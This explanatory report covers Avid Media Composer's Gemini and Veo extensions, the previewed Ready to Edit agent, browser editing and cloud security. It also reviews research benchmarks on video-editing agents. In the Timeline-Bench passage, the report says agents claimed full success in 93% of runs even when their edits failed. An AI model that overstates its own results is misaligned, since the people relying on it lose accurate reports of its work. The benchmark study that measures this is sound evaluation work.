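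| Attempts at one eight-second shot | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| 5 | $6.00 | $16.00 |
| 20 | $24.00 | $64.00 |

Five attempts at the hospital exterior would therefore cost between $6 and $16, plus the editor's time. That is far less than sending out a crew, but the production still has to send one if it wants the real shot. It is fairer to compare the generated clip with a storyboard drawing or a black screen, which may cost nothing extra but gives a poorer idea of how the scene will play.

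### Clip length, resolution and watermarks

Avid's launch article doesn't name the supported model versions or give the clips' length and resolution. In April, Streaming Media reported that Avid had not released details of output formats, although Media Composer supports Avid's own DNx editing format. Staff at the demonstration said that clip length would depend on the user's type of Google account.

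Other products that use Veo give a rough idea of what to expect, though Avid may have chosen different settings. Adobe's *Generate videos using Google’s Veo video generation models*, last updated in March 2026, lists Veo 2, Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast as options in the Firefly video editor, at 720p or 1080p. An earlier version of Google Vids limited Veo 2 clips to eight seconds at 720p and 24 frames a second, according to Neowin's *You can now generate custom video clips in Google Vids*.

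Eight seconds is enough for most establishing shots. Resolution doesn't matter for a placeholder in a rough cut, but it would be a bigger problem than length if an editor wanted to keep the clip in the finished film. A 1080p frame is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. Cropping it to the widescreen shape of many feature films, 2.39 times as wide as it is high, leaves about 803 rows of pixels. A 4K cinema copy in that shape measures 4,096 by 1,716 pixels, so the cropped clip has less than a quarter of the pixels it needs. Software can enlarge the clip, but the added detail would be artificial.

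Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to the video that Veo generates, and Google's software can later detect it. Avid's launch article doesn't mention watermarks. Assistant editors need a more visible marker, because a realistic placeholder looks like any other clip in the bin. In April, Hollingsworth told ProVideo Coalition that "at the very least we want to be able to flag" generated material. Avid did not list such a flag among the features it launched in November, so productions may need their own system, such as reserving a clip colour for generated clips and starting their names with TEMP.

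### Changing a shot with Modify Video

With Modify Video, the editor selects a clip and types the change they want. The extension returns the altered version as a separate piece of media and leaves the original unchanged. Avid suggests using it to remove a distracting object, add a temporary graphic, or show a visual effects company how to fix a continuity error.

The last of these is probably the safest use. An editor who wants a modern car removed from a period street can send the effects artists a rough version along with the original. The artists can see which car to remove and what should replace it, and they do the final work with their own tools.

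Avid's other example is more ambitious. According to Creamer, editors could remove a boom microphone from a shot, "potentially avoiding a reshoot". If the altered shot is only a placeholder, the production still needs a clean one for the finished film. The edit would therefore avoid a reshoot only if the altered footage stayed in the film or convinced the producers that an effects artist could fix the shot.

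An effects artist would normally remove the microphone by covering it with clean background from another frame, leaving the actor's face untouched. A generative model may redraw more of the picture. If it slightly changes the actor's mouth or the image grain, the shot may no longer match the ones around it. Avid has not explained how Modify Video limits its changes to the object the editor names, and it warns that "results will vary". An editor should compare the original and modified clips frame by frame before showing anyone the new one as a finished repair.

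### Describing footage with Analyze Video

Analyze Video describes existing clips rather than creating new pictures. The editor or assistant selects clips, a Gemini model analyses them, and the extension adds a description to each clip's metadata. Users can customise the descriptions. According to Kurz, the extension does not overwrite existing metadata, so an assistant's notes remain even if the model makes a mistake.

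Unlike Content Core, Ready to Play works only on clips that someone selects in Media Composer. That could suit a small documentary team that has 60 hours of interviews and street scenes but no company archive. The team could ask for the same details about every clip, such as the shot size, the weather, and whether anyone is looking at the camera.

Consistent wording would help editors search the bins later. Media Composer 2026.8, released in September, lets users choose which bin column to search, according to Avid. If one description calls a vehicle a "van" and another calls it a "truck", a search for one word may miss clips described with the other. Avid does not list semantic search among Ready to Play's functions, so it would help if an assistant specified the vocabulary in the instructions.

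Describing footage costs much less than creating it. The $3.20 that Google charged for one eight-second Veo 3.1 clip would pay to input about 12 hours of footage into Gemini 3.8 Flash at the default resolution. Somebody still has to check the descriptions, because a wrong name or place could end up in a finished documentary.

The descriptions are also the easiest part of Ready to Play for outsiders to test. An assistant editor could log 50 clips by hand, run Analyze Video on the same clips, and count the errors and omissions. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other independent trial of the released extension. The trade press reports by Creamer, Kurz and Stout describe the extension's functions and terms of access but don't include results from using it.

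### Who can use it and what they pay

Avid offers the free extension only to Ultimate and Enterprise customers, so editors with the Standard version of Media Composer would have to upgrade to use it. Avid's product page lists the full price of Standard as $259.99 a year, $280 less than Ultimate.

Users also need a Google Cloud billing account, although earlier statements had suggested that a Gemini account would be enough. ProVideo Coalition reported in April that any Gemini account should work, but that the details were not final. In September the companies said that editors could use "their existing Gemini accounts". Many people pay a fixed monthly price for Gemini, whereas Google Cloud usually charges by usage, so an editor who already pays for Gemini may still need a second account.

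Setting one up takes some technical knowledge. Google Cloud instructs developers to create a project, check that billing is on, and enable the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Some of these steps require special permissions. At a large studio, the IT department would probably handle the setup, but a freelance editor would have to do it alone. Google gives new customers $300 in credit to try its services.

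The bill is hard to predict because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a shot will need. An eight-part series with 15 temporary shots per episode needs 120 in total. At launch prices, generating them costs $720 if the editors use Veo 3.1 Fast and need five attempts per shot, or $7,680 if they use the standard model and need 20. The finished episodes might contain the same number of generated shots in both cases, or none.

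Other charges may apply. According to Michigan State University's *Generative AI Platforms*, the cost of Vertex AI depends on computing, data storage and the number of requests. Avid could make budgeting easier by showing the likely price before an editor submits a request, but its launch article mentions no such feature, only that customers manage their usage, credits and billing with Google. To control spending, a production could start by giving each editor a monthly allowance and using the cheaper model for first attempts.

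### When the placeholder stays in the film

Hollingsworth told TechRadar that editors could use temporary shots the way they use temporary music. But directors often grow attached to the music in a rough cut, a problem that composers call "temp love". Stanley Kubrick commissioned a score from Alex North for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then released the film with the classical recordings he had used while editing. A director who has watched a generated shot of a harbour for three weeks may grow attached to it too, especially if the real shot is expensive.

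Some productions already use generated footage in their final cut. In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* included a building collapse made with generative AI, and that the team had finished it ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects. Netflix knew about that shot and the effect was planned, but a forgotten placeholder is riskier for a production because it may have gone unchecked.

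One reason to check is that copyright may not protect generated footage. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output. Copyright can still protect what people add, including how they select and arrange generated material. A film with one generated establishing shot would keep its protection as a whole, but the producer might be unable to stop others from copying that shot. If an editor changes a shot with Modify Video, the original photography would remain protected, but the parts the model added might not be.

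Other countries may treat the same clip differently, so a distributor that sells a film around the world can't rely on one country's rules. The UK's copyright act of 1988 gave 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author, although the government consulted in December 2024 on removing that protection.

The other copyright risk is that a generated clip may copy somebody else's work. In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging that Google's AI services, including Veo, infringed its copyrights. The hospital exterior is a fairly safe request, since many buildings look like that, but a prompt for a spaceship "in the style of" a famous film is much riskier. Since 2023, Google Cloud has promised to defend customers against some copyright claims over generated output, subject to conditions. A producer would need to confirm that the promise covers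 the model and the intended use.

In guidance published in August 2025, Netflix asks its production partners to disclose how they plan to use generative AI. A use is simplest when the material is temporary, does not copy protected work, and does not replace a performance or union-covered work without consent. Netflix also expects the tools not to store, reuse or train on production data. A partner that can't confirm all of these conditions may need written approval. The hospital placeholder could therefore be straightforward while it is temporary, but the production could need to talk to Netflix again if the director decides to keep it.

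Other studios often set such terms in private contracts, so the editor may not know them. Distributors also commonly require a producer to guarantee that it owns or has licensed everything in the film, which is harder to do when a generated clip is unlabelled.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said in its April 2025 rules for the next year's Oscars that using generative AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. It said voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. A generated establishing shot would not have disqualified a film under that wording. The Academy revises its rules every year, so a production should check those for its own year of release.

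Documentaries face a stricter standard because viewers take the pictures as evidence. A generated shot of a hospital could mislead them about a real place, whereas in a drama the hospital is fictional anyway. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers and producers, published guidelines in 2024 that call on productions to be open with audiences about generated material and to keep careful internal records.

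Avid responds to all these concerns by telling customers to always review outputs for "quality, rights, and suitability before use". This is sensible advice, but it leaves customers with the work and much of the risk. An editor can judge quality by watching the clip, but judging the rights may take a lawyer, along with the prompt, the name of the model and a record of any image the editor supplied. Productions would be wise to save those details when they create the clip, since the person who typed the prompt may have left by the time the film is delivered.

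## Preparing an edit by written instruction with Ready to Edit

Ready to Edit is Avid's tool for preparing footage from typed instructions. In August 2026, Avid described it as a panel inside Media Composer and scheduled the first demonstrations for IBC. Media Composer 2026.8, which went on sale on 1 September, did not include it.

### What Avid showed at IBC

In the joint release with Google on the opening day of the show, Avid (2026) said editors could ask the tool to sync media, transcribe and align dialogue, and organise the project's bins. Media Composer users could already do all of this by hand or with separate tools such as PhraseFind AI and ScriptSync AI. The new part seems to be that an editor can ask for several of these jobs in one written request. Avid gave no timings or error rates for any of them.

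The companies again wrote in the present tense about Ready to Edit, although it was a preview, and Avid does not appear to have released it since. On 10 November, Avid called Ready to Play "the first capability" in a series it had previewed with Ready to Edit, which implies that Ready to Edit was not yet out. In early December, Avid was promoting Ready to Play on its home page.

Ready to Edit organises the footage a production already has, while Ready to Play works on individual clips and, by Avid's account, leaves every choice about the sequence to the editor. Some reports confuse the two tools. gen-ai.news' *Avid Moves Into the AI Age With Its Ready to Play* (2026) says Avid first previewed Ready to Play "under the name Ready to Edit", and Kurz's headline swapped the names. A reader of either could conclude that Media Composer now syncs rushes on request.

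### How an editing agent works

Avid has not published a technical description of Ready to Edit, but researchers have described similar systems in detail. In *Cassette-Editor*, one of the clearest accounts, Zeng and Zhong (2026) describe an editing program they built that a person and an agent can both use.

A language model produces text, so it can't open a project or move a clip by itself. Developers connect it to a program, called a harness, that supplies information about the project and makes the changes the model requests. In Cassette-Editor, the harness gives the model transcripts, shot descriptions and their positions in the current edit. If a person moves an answer to the end of the film, the model receives the new position the next time it reads the project.

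The model then works out which changes the instruction requires and in what order, since an agent can't group two cameras before it has synced them. It requests each change in a fixed format that specifies the clip and the new setting.

An agent can do only what its functions allow. *Auto-Director* (2026) describes EditDuet, a 2025 system that paired an editor with a critic that commented on the draft. According to Zeng and Zhong, EditDuet sometimes failed because the critic's comments called for transitions that the editor had no function to insert. Media Composer may be getting better equipped for agents. Digital Production's *Media Composer 2026.8 Changes Shared Projects* (2026) reports that Avid expanded the functions that let other software work with sequences.

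Even a simple change affects other parts of an edit. In one of Zeng and Zhong's examples, deleting a two-second clip moves every later clip two seconds earlier and removes the dissolve into the deleted clip. The harness calculates these effects, so the model doesn't have to list them.

Cassette-Editor then tries the change on a copy of the project and tests the result against 110 rules, such as whether a dissolve has enough spare footage on both sides of the cut. If the change breaks an important rule, the real project stays unchanged and the model receives a note on what went wrong. In one test, the agent tried to attach a piece of music one frame too early. The harness rejected the edit, and the agent corrected the music's position without redoing the rest.

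Cassette-Editor saves a valid change immediately, and the user can undo it later. Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* describes a setting that requires approval before every action. Avid promises that editors will keep creative control, but it has not said whether Ready to Edit asks for approval before changing a project. Asking first would be safer for syncing, because so much later work depends on the sync being correct.

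### Syncing a two-camera interview

Suppose a documentary crew films an interview with one camera on the guest and another on the interviewer, while a separate recorder captures both microphones. The assistant editor types, "Sync both cameras to the recorder, transcribe the conversation, label the speakers, and put each question in its own bin."

If all three devices shared a timecode, the software can match the time stamps. Otherwise, it can compare the recorder's sound with the rough sound from each camera's built-in microphone. It slides one recording along the other and, at each position, multiplies the loudness values that line up and adds the products. The position with the highest total is usually the right one.

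Suppose the recorder's audio has loudness levels of 1, 1, 9, 2, 1, 5 over six frames, and the camera's audio has levels of 9, 2, 1, 5 over four. The 9 is the clap of the slate, the hinged board that crews snap shut to mark the start of a take.

| Where the camera's sound starts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| With the recorder | 9×1 + 2×1 + 1×9 + 5×2 | 30 |
| One frame later | 9×1 + 2×9 + 1×2 + 5×1 | 34 |
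| Two frames later | 9×9 + 2×2 + 1×1 + 5×5 | 111 |

The third position matches best, so the camera started two frames after the recorder. Real software compares thousands of values a second and adjusts for differences in volume, but it can still choose the wrong position. If someone claps the slate twice, half a second apart, and the interviewer's camera records only one clap clearly, the software may match it to the wrong one, leaving the interviewer's picture 12 frames out of sync at 24 frames a second.

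The mistake won't show in the transcript, which is made from the recorder's audio and has every word correct. The agent next groups the two cameras, which builds the error into the group clip. The editor might then use Multicam Auto Cut, which Avid released in Media Composer 2026.8. According to ProVideo Coalition, the user assigns each speaker to a camera and Media Composer cuts to whoever is talking. The cuts match the sound, but the interviewer's lips are half a second out of sync whenever the picture switches to them, so one wrong match produces 40 bad shots if the interviewer asks 40 questions.

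A worse error would be to match the camera footage to sound from a different take. The bin for question three might then contain footage of question two, and an editor who searched the transcript for a phrase would open the wrong footage. Checks of the project's structure might miss this, since every file is present and there are no gaps. Someone has to watch the interviewer speak, or the software has to compare lip movements with the sound, to catch the error.

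Even a very accurate syncing tool's work needs checking. If a tool syncs 98% of recordings correctly and a production makes 40 recordings in a day, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. An assistant editor would have to check all 40, unless the tool could reliably flag doubtful matches. Checking a few seconds of each is still much quicker than syncing them all by hand. The best time to check is before the agent starts on the groups and bins.

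### Building other agents with Avid Assist

Ready to Edit handles jobs that Avid has chosen, while Avid Assist, a part of Content Core, is meant to let customers build agents for their own jobs. Assist controls what each agent may open or change in the customer's media. A broadcaster could, for instance, let an agent collect footage for the evening bulletin and put it in a bin, but not delete or publish anything. Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but an agent with permission to sync footage could still sync it wrongly.

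Avid describes Assist as "LLM-agnostic", meaning it works with any large language model, so customers don't have to use Google's. In the same release, Avid announced support for Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to models from several companies. But Content Core uses Gemini to analyse video, so a customer who runs an agent on another company's model could still depend on Google for the footage descriptions the agent reads.

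Avid has not made the same promise about Ready to Edit or said whether it is built on Assist. The joint release doesn't name the model behind Ready to Edit. When Avid announced Assist, it did not name a customer that had built an agent with Assist.

### Matching styles and filling timelines

The companies were more ambitious in April. TV Tech's *Avid and Google Cloud Partner on Delivering Agentic AI to Media Production* reported that they wanted to change editing from "a mostly manual process" into an AI-assisted one, and Google's Anil Jain described an agent that would match styles and fill timelines. In September, Jain said the new tools would "handle tedious production logistics", which describes Ready to Edit much better.

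To fill a timeline, an agent has to choose shots, put them in order, and decide where each one starts and ends. The tasks Avid lists for Ready to Edit all come before those decisions. The closest feature customers can use is Multicam Auto Cut, which adds cuts to a sequence based on who is speaking, not what matters in the story. If the interviewer asked a question as the guest started to cry, it would cut away from the guest.

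The companies have never defined "matching styles". It could mean making two shots similar in colour and framing, or cutting a new episode at the pace of the last one. Avid has not shown Ready to Edit doing either.

Starting with preparation makes sense because an assistant can check in seconds whether two recordings are in sync, while a rough cut has no single correct answer. Research on editing agents shows a large difference between these two kinds of work.

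### Agents do well on exact requests

Zeng and Zhong tested their agent on two finished interview documentaries, each a little over three minutes long. They wrote 31 requests, such as adding a caption when a speaker says a certain phrase, or removing a line and closing the gap, and ran each one three times. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, passed 92 of the 93 trials. The same model with more basic tools passed 48. With the full system, each success took the agent 74 seconds and cost less than two cents on average, excluding the initial analysis of the footage.

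They also tested whether the model could work out the consequences of its own edits. On requests that affected many later clips, the number of trials passed fell from 230 of 232 to 199. In every failure, clips attached to an interview no longer lined up with the words they belonged to. As with the sync problem, the agent made the requested change but left related material in the wrong place.

The results are encouraging for Ready to Edit, since requests to sync and sort are also exact. But Zeng and Zhong wrote both the requests and the pass criteria, and started from tidy projects. They did not test syncing or score how the edits looked. The other main studies also have little on syncing, the first job in Avid's list, so there is almost no independent evidence on it.

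### Rough cuts are much harder

Early systems let the model make only limited decisions. *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (2025) describes a system that indexes long films by plot, character and emotion, and calls the coordination between its agents "still largely scripted". Researchers have since given agents whole assignments and compared the results with professionals' work.

*AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks created with 20 people from the video industry. The researchers tested seven models in 20 combinations of model and harness, and the best combination scored about 31% overall.

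| Task | Best agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the clips that match a storyboard | 38% | 81% |
| Turn a long video into a trailer, recap or other short piece | 30% | 95% |

The storyboard score corrects for guessing. With three candidate clips for each shot, a score of 38% means the agent chose correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 87% for the experts. Each wrong clip differed from the right one in only one way, such as camera angle or shot size.

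This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether agents can match styles. Scores fell by 27 percentage points when Cao and colleagues removed the written description of each shot from the storyboard, but changed by only one point when they removed the camera movement. The agents mostly matched what a shot contained and ignored how the crew had filmed it, whereas human editors pay close attention to both.

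In another set of tasks, agents had to find and fix a fault in a video. In most failures they worked on the wrong part, typically missing the fault by 15 to more than 100 seconds. Agents scored 13 points higher when told where the fault was, so finding it was only part of the problem.

The tools around a model also make a large difference. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on the storyboard task in one harness and 18% in another. *VIVID* (2026), a system from November, gives existing coding agents new ways to view and edit media without retraining the model.

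Newer models still failed most editing assignments. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested 16 agents on 56 assignments that involved turning raw footage into a finished video, such as a 60-second commercial from about four hours of rushes. To succeed, an agent had to meet the technical requirements, follow the brief, and pass a quality test based on the preferences of 43 video editors. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some written editing advice, succeeded on 15 assignments, or 26.8%. The average was 14%. These figures aren't comparable with the 31% in *AgenticVBench*, where agents could earn partial credit for a task.

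The editors also compared each agent's video with a professional edit without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional version in 83.5% of judgments and the agent's in 11.1%, and had no preference in the rest. The quality test was strict because the agent's edit had to score somewhat higher than the professional one, but the editors' preferences support its results.

Of the 771 failed videos, 562 were usable files that followed the brief and failed only the quality test. The agents changed shots 0.72 times as often as the professionals, and editors often preferred the professional version for its polish and choice of shots. Agents did relatively better at story, particularly in scripted scenes, where editors preferred the agents' version or saw no difference in 28.7% of judgments on one group of tasks.

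One reason may be that most of the agents worked from still frames and transcripts instead of watching the footage as an editor would, so they had little direct sense of rhythm. They did check their finished videos, but only 5.5% of the problems they reported concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the editors' comments. In 93% of runs, the agent claimed full success in its final message, so an agent's own report is a poor guide to the quality of a rough cut.

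Gupta and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra edit in DaVinci Resolve, a rival of Media Composer, by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. It succeeded on 2 assignments this way and on 12 when it worked through code. It sometimes left in slates and crew talk, including a shout of "Action!" Avid can avoid this problem by giving Ready to Edit direct access to Media Composer's functions.

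Each agent attempted each assignment only once, so small differences between the top agents mean little. Most of the 43 editors had no more than three years' experience. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which was not in the test. Zeng and Zhong tested that model on a simpler task, choosing the most important 15% of a silent web video. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 23.1 for agreement with human choices and their own agent scored 23.8, while people scored 25.0 for agreement with one another. Finding important moments may therefore be a smaller obstacle than turning them into a good scene.

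### Refining a cut with the editor in charge

After the rough cut, editors make many small changes to timing. They may hold a silence for a few more frames, or start the next speaker's voice before cutting to their face. *Micro-Edits* (Tran, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this stage, built at Cornell University and Adobe. The tool suggests places to cut, and the editor decides whether to use them.

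The tool first finds the moments when a visible person isn't speaking. It can then move the picture around a cut earlier or later without showing lips that don't match the sound. Within those limits, it looks for good cutting points, such as the middle of a gesture that both cameras filmed. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash helps find these points by comparing numbered frames from the two shots.

Tran and colleagues tested the tool with 16 experienced editors, six in a first study and ten in a second. Each editor refined two one-minute dialogue scenes, one by hand and one with the tool. They gave it a median score of 7 out of 7 for efficiency in both studies. The most popular feature was a browser for reaction shots, which nine of the ten editors in the second study gave full marks. Markers for cutting just before a blink were less popular, with a median score of 4.5 in that study. Only four of the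 16 editors normally used that technique.

The researchers have complete activity records for nine editors. With the tool, they made an average of 1.4 changes a minute, down from 4.9, but their sessions took 13.1 minutes instead of 11.4. One editor, who went from 6 minutes to 17, accounts for most of the increase. Without that person, the average difference is about half a minute, so it is fairer to say the tool saved effort but not time. Many editors used the saved effort to try more versions, and on average they spent 3.6 minutes looking through reaction shots.

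This matters for Avid's claims because a tool can remove a lot of manual work without shortening the schedule. The effect might be different for preparation, where an assistant editor has little reason to try several ways of syncing the same interview. The study was small and used short scenes that the researchers had already assembled. The editors rated their own results, and no independent viewers compared the finished scenes to check whether making extra versions had improved them.

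## Editing in a browser and the choice of cloud

Avid and Google Cloud also introduced a version of Media Composer for Google's Chrome browser in the joint release that described Ready to Edit. Film editors have usually worked on powerful computers with a fast connection to their stored footage. In a browser, an editor could cut the same footage on a laptop at home, provided the software sends far less data than the camera recorded.

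### How an editor cuts footage from a distance

The browser plays the proxies that customers upload to Content Core, and it loads part of each clip ahead of playback, as a video website does. The proxies are in 1080p, according to Avid's *Using the Player Monitor and Tabs*. If someone opens a clip that has no proxy yet, the software makes one, though the request may wait behind other jobs.

Avid doesn't give the proxies' data rate, but 1080p video for the web often runs at 2 to 8 megabits a second. Many cameras and external recorders can record in Apple's ProRes 422 HQ format, which takes about 707 megabits a second for ultra-high-definition (UHD) video at 24 frames a second. Uncompressed UHD video at that frame rate takes 5,972 megabits a second (3,840 × 2,160 pixels × 30 bits per pixel × 24 frames).

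| One hour of footage | Megabits per second | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed UHD | 5,972 | 2,687 GB | 60 hours |
| ProRes 422 HQ, UHD | 707 | 318 GB | 7 hours |
| 1080p proxy, higher quality | 8 | 3.6 GB | 5 minutes |
| 1080p proxy, lower quality | 2 | 0.9 GB | 72 seconds |

On a 100-megabit connection, an editor could play four camera angles at once as 8-megabit proxies, but not even one ProRes original. But a 1080p proxy has only a quarter of the pixels of a UHD frame, so the editor may not notice that a shot is slightly out of focus.

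An edit takes up very little space because a sequence is a list of instructions. One instruction might be to play clip A012 from 01:14:07:12 to 01:14:11:12, starting two minutes into the film. The numbers are hours, minutes, seconds and frames, so the shot lasts four seconds. If each instruction took 500 bytes, a film with 2,000 cuts would need one megabyte, the same as one second of proxy video at 8 megabits per second.

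Avid says Content Core lets several people edit one sequence at the same time. This is practical because the software can send each person the changes without sending the whole film again. A colleague watching the sequence sees new edits shortly after the editor makes them, although a shot the colleague hasn't viewed before may briefly appear black.

When the cut is finished, software finds the original of each clip and takes the same frames from it, a step editors call the conform. Only the footage used in the film has to move, which for a 90-minute film in ProRes 422 HQ is about 477 GB plus a few spare frames around each cut. By comparison, 100 hours of rushes would fill 31.8 TB.

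Editors already use proxies in the desktop program. *Avid Proxy Workflow*, a guide on Frame.io's site, explains how to link to camera files, make proxies and relink to the originals. Relinking depends on good record-keeping. Emerson College's *Proxies in Avid Media Composer* tells students to keep proxies and originals in separate bins so that they can swap one for the other.

In the browser, Content Core's Player counts every clip from zero, while its Web Editor can also show the source timecode. If a producer watches a clip in the Player and notes a good answer at 00:03:10:00, an editor who treats that number as source timecode will go to the wrong place.

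A sequence can also end up with the wrong frame rate. Avid's *Configuring the Web Editor Settings* explains that the rate locks when the user adds the first clip, and that the software can copy the rate from that clip. If an editor starts a 24-frame drama with a phone video and the software copies its rate of 30 frames a second, the editor would have to begin a new sequence.

### What customers can use today

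On 27 August 2026, Avid promised IBC visitors a preview of its "vision for browser-based Media Composer workflows", beginning with web editing inside Content Core. RedShark News described the IBC demonstration as a first preview. Teams would review and prepare footage in the browser, then move to the desktop program for detailed editing. Avid said the browser tools would extend desktop Media Composer, not replace it.

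Fifteen days later, Avid and Google said in the joint release that Media Composer was "now available within the Google Chrome browser". The trade press adopted this stronger wording. Kurz (2026), in *Avid, Google Extend Strategic Partnership, Showcase Collaboration At IBC2026*, reported the introduction of a browser-based Media Composer, and Priestley (2026), in *Avid announces Google browser-based Media Composer*, called it a launch.

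The joint release gives no price, system requirements or instructions for getting access, so the software may not have been on sale when it was demonstrated. The companies had also described the Gemini extension in the present tense months before its release.

Customers can use the Web Editor in Content Core. Avid previewed it well before the Google partnership. At the NAB Show in April 2025, Avid (2025) showed a web editor built on technology from CuttingRoom, initially as part of its newsroom product Wolftech News. Browser editing was among the features of Content Core when Avid (2025) announced the platform that September, and Avid's *Inside the Latest Releases* (2026) lists browser editing in the platform's first release, dated 18 April 2026. Avid (2018) had already promoted a web version of MediaCentral in which users could edit on a laptop or mobile device.

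According to Avid, the current Web Editor has multiple video and audio tracks, animated graphics templates, and tools for reformatting video for different platforms. In July, Avid (2026) added a way to send a project for approval without leaving the editor, and said that nearly every customer had asked for it. These features would suit a news team that needs a report for the evening bulletin and a vertical version for phones.

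Avid's product page for the Web Editor doesn't mention some tools that film editors need, such as ScriptSync and multicamera grouping. Its manual lists Web Editor sequences, but not Media Composer sequences, among those the Player can play. Before relying on a browser version, a film editor would want to know whether a Media Composer sequence opens there with its effects intact and returns to the desktop unchanged.

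Avid hasn't said whether "browser-based Media Composer" is the Web Editor under a better-known name, an expanded version of it, or a separate program. Its short public summaries of the Content Core releases of 29 September and 5 November don't mention Media Composer in a browser. In early December, the Google item on Avid's home page still linked to the September press release rather than a product page. Customers can edit in a browser, but probably not yet with anything close to the full Media Composer.

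Avid's Edit On Demand let editors work away from their desks by running Media Composer on a virtual desktop in the cloud and streaming the screen to them (Avid, 2021). This approach gives editors the desktop program's tools, but the customer has to rent a powerful computer for each editor. The weekly plan in 2021 included 40 hours of editing per person and 250 GB of downloads, enough for about 47 minutes of UHD footage in ProRes 422 HQ.

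Avid (2026) said in April that Amazon MGM Studios also runs Media Composer in the cloud and can set up editing systems around the world "in minutes". Those systems run on Amazon's cloud.

In the spring of 2026, Avid required Content Core customers to run a cluster of at least three MediaCentral servers and one or more workstations to make proxies, so a freelance editor couldn't start cutting with only Chrome. Avid and Google claimed that the expanded partnership would remove "the constraints of physical hardware", which may be true at the editor's desk.

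On 10 November, Avid (2026) announced that its recording software, Stream IO, can send proxies to Content Core during a live recording, a simpler route that bypasses MediaCentral. The high-resolution footage stays on site. Avid currently offers this connection only as a proof of concept.

### What Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply

On 7 April 2026, nine days before the Google announcement, Avid described Content Core as "built on AWS" (Amazon Web Services). In its release of 8 September, Avid gave Amazon, Google and Microsoft different roles.

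| Company | What it supplies, according to Avid |
|---|---|
| Amazon | The platform on which Content Core runs, storage for media, and access to AI models through Bedrock |
| Google | Gemini models for analysing and searching video, and BigQuery for production data |
| Microsoft | Support for running Content Core in a customer's own Azure account, and for indexing and streaming media stored there |

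Customers have the most choice over storage. The Site Engine is the part of Content Core that runs in a customer's own cloud account, and Avid supports it on all three companies' clouds. A broadcaster that keeps its archive with Microsoft therefore doesn't have to move it to Google to use Google's search.

That broadcaster would still depend on Amazon and Google. Under Avid's network requirements, which predate the September upgrade, customers must allow connections to Amazon services for storage, sign-in and security credentials, and to Google services for storage and sign-in. The addresses for customers in the Americas include the name of Amazon's data centre region in northern Virginia. A fault in that region on 20 October 2025 disrupted websites and apps around the world. A similar fault could lock editors out of Content Core even if their footage was safe on Microsoft's cloud, while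 someone using desktop Media Composer with local storage could keep working.

Using several suppliers can make outages more frequent when a task needs all of them. If each of the three clouds worked 99.9% of the time, each would be down for about nine hours a year. A search that needed all three would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year if their faults were unrelated.

Replacing Google would also mean analysing the whole archive again with another company's model, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. A large broadcaster could afford that at Google's listed prices, but if Avid changed suppliers, many customers would have to do it at once. Changing storage is easier, although a customer may have to pay to transfer its files out of the old cloud.

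### Where the footage goes

Avid and Google say the Site Engine keeps high-resolution footage and the computing work in the customer's cloud account, while Content Core manages the processing centrally. Studios have supported this idea for years. MovieLabs, a research organisation set up by the major Hollywood studios, argued in 2019 that applications should come to the media instead of productions sending copies to each application. Avid cited MovieLabs' plan in its April release about Amazon.

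The companies made this promise about high-resolution files and did not mention proxies. In the spring, Content Core sent proxies to Google for analysis. Avid may handle them differently for Site Engine customers, but it hasn't said so. Where the proxies go matters because a 1080p copy of an unreleased film is good enough to watch, so a thief wouldn't need the original.

Ready to Play sends footage to Google separately. Avid says that Google services process any media an editor sends through the extension, using a Google account that the customer manages. The extension doesn't process the whole project in the background, but even one selected clip could reveal how a series ends. A studio that uses the Site Engine to keep its originals on Amazon's cloud would also need a rule about Ready to Play, because an editor who used it to remove a microphone from a shot could send the clip to Google.

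Avid says Content Core separates each customer's data, gives users only the permissions their jobs require, and logs sign-in attempts and access decisions. Administrators can also block downloads of finished videos, which Avid suggests for sensitive material. Someone could still film the screen with a phone, so studios often put the viewer's name across the picture as a watermark.

Users can reach Content Core without a virtual private network, which makes working from home easier but might also let a thief with a stolen password sign in from anywhere. Content Core relies on the customer's own sign-in system, so the customer has to make sure it requires a second proof of identity.

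### Leaks of unreleased films

Past leaks show why studios worry about working copies. In 2009, a version of *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* with some of its effects missing appeared online about a month before release. In 2017, hackers stole episodes of Netflix's *Orange Is the New Black* from Larson Studios, a small sound company in Hollywood, and published them even though Larson had paid a ransom. In August 2024, low-quality copies of unreleased Netflix episodes, including some from *Arcane*, leaked after a security breach at a post-production supplier.

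None of these leaks required camera originals, and the two Netflix leaks came through suppliers. Every company that holds a proxy is another possible source. However, a large cloud company probably protects its computers better than a small sound studio can, and with browser playback fewer people need copies on laptops and portable drives. Moving to the cloud could therefore make leaks less likely, but a single stolen account might expose more material.

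### Training models on customers' footage

Studios also worry that an AI company could train its models on their footage. A model trained on an unreleased series might reproduce a character or a set for another customer. A studio that allowed this training for free might also be giving away data it could sell. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film and television library.

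In 2025, Google Cloud's service terms barred the company from training or fine-tuning AI models on customers' data without their permission. According to Google's documentation that year, Gemini could still cache customers' inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours, and Google might log some prompts to check for abuse. Customers could turn off the cache, and some could ask to be exempt from the logging.

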